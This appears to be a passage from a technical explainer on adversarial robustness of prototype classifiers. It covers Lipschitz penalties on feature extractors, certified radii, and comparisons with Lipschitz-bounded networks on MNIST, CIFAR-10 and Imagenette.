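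The gap could come from a loose bound or a weak attack. There is good evidence that the bound is loose, since it applies the triangle inequality repeatedly and Voráček and Hein found that the GLVQ bound is far below the exact value. Severe gradient masking, which would weaken the attack, is less likely because the units are wide. Training starts with σ = 58, at which a Gaussian unit still outputs 0.18 at a squared distance of 100. But nobody has computed the exact values for the component networks, so the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between the two figures.

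Saralajew, Rana and colleagues do not settle why shallow networks that they did not train for robustness also did well under attack. They could not reliably train exponential units on top of a deep feature extractor. Their deep version, which identifies bird species and car models, uses inner products instead. They state that their robustness analysis would hold only in its feature space.

### From feature space back to the image

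A deep feature extractor voids all these guarantees, because it can stretch small image changes. Khan and colleagues state a theorem that repairs this under one condition, which they call "admittedly, somewhat trivial". Suppose no feature change of length up to ε can alter the label, and the extractor f stretches changes around x by a factor of at most L:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

A certified radius of ε in feature space gives a certified radius of ε/L in the image, because an image change of at most ε/L moves the features by at most L × ε/L = ε, which leaves the label unchanged. For the exact feature radius of 1.14 from the example, an extractor with L = 50 gives a certified radius of 0.023 in the image.

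The radius depends on how far apart the classes are relative to how much the extractor stretches distances, so making L small is not enough. Shrinking all the features and prototypes reduces ε by the same factor as L. At the extreme, a network that maps every image to the same point has L = 0 and cannot classify anything.

### Lipschitz training

Khan and colleagues tried to obtain a small L by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each training image x, they draw a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise and penalise

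max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

with L set to 0.032. This takes one extra pass through the extractor, which is much cheaper than adversarial training.

They trained two small convolutional extractors, one with the penalty and one without, on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On each frozen extractor they compared the same three last layers as before (softmax, a linear SVM, and one prototype per class trained with GLVQ). Each prototype is an image that passes through the extractor, so a person can look at it.

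The gain was clearest on MNIST, where combining the penalty with GLVQ gave 52.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.20, while every classifier without the penalty fell to about zero. The next table gives clean accuracy and the average ℓ2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to flip a label.

| Dataset and last layer | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Change needed, no penalty | Change needed, penalty |
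|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax | 98.2% | 98.4% | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| MNIST, GLVQ | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10, GLVQ | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Imagenette, GLVQ | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.39 | 0.41 |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the change needed to fool the classifier with either last layer, without reducing clean accuracy. On the photographs in CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, it lowered clean accuracy. Under this attack, it gave no gain on CIFAR-10, and the gain on Imagenette was within the variation between runs. The penalty did give some benefit on the photographs under PGD, where the SVM with the penalty was the strongest classifier on Imagenette, ahead of GLVQ.

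The MNIST result of 52.9% accuracy under an attack at ε = 0.20 also looks modest beside older ones. In 2020, GLVQ on raw pixels had a certified accuracy of 79.4% at ε = 0.3. For digits, the deep extractor made the classifier slightly more accurate but much less robust.

The 52.9% may still be too high, because PGD ran from a single random start and did not try each wrong class in turn. It followed the GLVQ loss, which involves only the nearest wrong prototype. Khan and colleagues name AutoAttack as a next step. They also report that in early experiments they mistakenly let the attack follow the full training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was.

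### Why the radius is not certified

The penalty discourages stretching but does not prevent it. At the chosen settings, the extractor exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, just under the limit, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, about two and a half times the limit. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the violations to 4%, 13% and 40%, but clean accuracy on Imagenette fell to 30.7%.

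Even a penalty of zero on every pair would not prove robustness to an attacker, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. The MNIST extractor has 784 inputs and 16 features. If it were linear near an image, it would stretch its most sensitive direction at least √(784/16) = 7 times as much as a typical random one. An average stretch of 0.028 would then mean a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.2, and a radius of ε/0.032 would be at least six times too large. This is only a rough guide, because the real extractor is not linear over the whole range of the noise. Computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their method's robustness as empirical.

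### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Other designers build the limit into the network. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches any change by at most the matrix's largest singular value, and a ReLU does not stretch changes at all. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore an upper limit on L for the whole network. This limit can be very loose, since ten layers with a largest singular value of 1.5 give a product of 58 even if the layers never all stretch the same change by the full amount. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every change, so their singular values are exactly 1 and the product does not grow.

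These networks usually end in an ordinary linear layer, and the composition theorem applies equally to them. The distance from a feature vector to the boundary between classes k and j is the difference between their logits divided by ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖. A nearest-centre layer can be written as a linear layer with weights 2μₖ, which turns this into the exact formula for two prototypes. With one prototype per class, the theorem is therefore no reason to prefer distances. The guarantee comes from the limit on L and the placement of the boundaries.

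Voráček and Hein compared their pixel prototypes with several such networks. For each ℓ2 budget, the table gives certified accuracy before the slash and accuracy under attack after it. The figures are from 2022, so they do not cover newer networks.

| Classifier | MNIST, 1.58 | CIFAR-10, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes on pixels | 73.0% / 73.0% | 41.9% / 41.9% |
| Network with a global limit on L (GloRob) | 62.8% / 81.9% | 58.4% / 69.2% |
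| Network with a limit on L near each image (LocLip) | 55.8% / 78.2% | 60.7% / 70.4% |
| Network trained with a tighter Lipschitz bound (BCP) | 47.9% / 64.7% | 51.3% / 60.8% |

On MNIST the prototypes had the highest certified accuracy, although two of the networks may be more robust, since their true accuracy lies between the two figures. On CIFAR-10 the networks' certified accuracy was 9 to 19 points higher than the prototypes'.

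Khan and colleagues did not test an extractor of this kind. Training their prototypes on one would make ε/L a real certificate, and comparing them with a linear layer on the same extractor would show whether the prototypes improve the guarantee.
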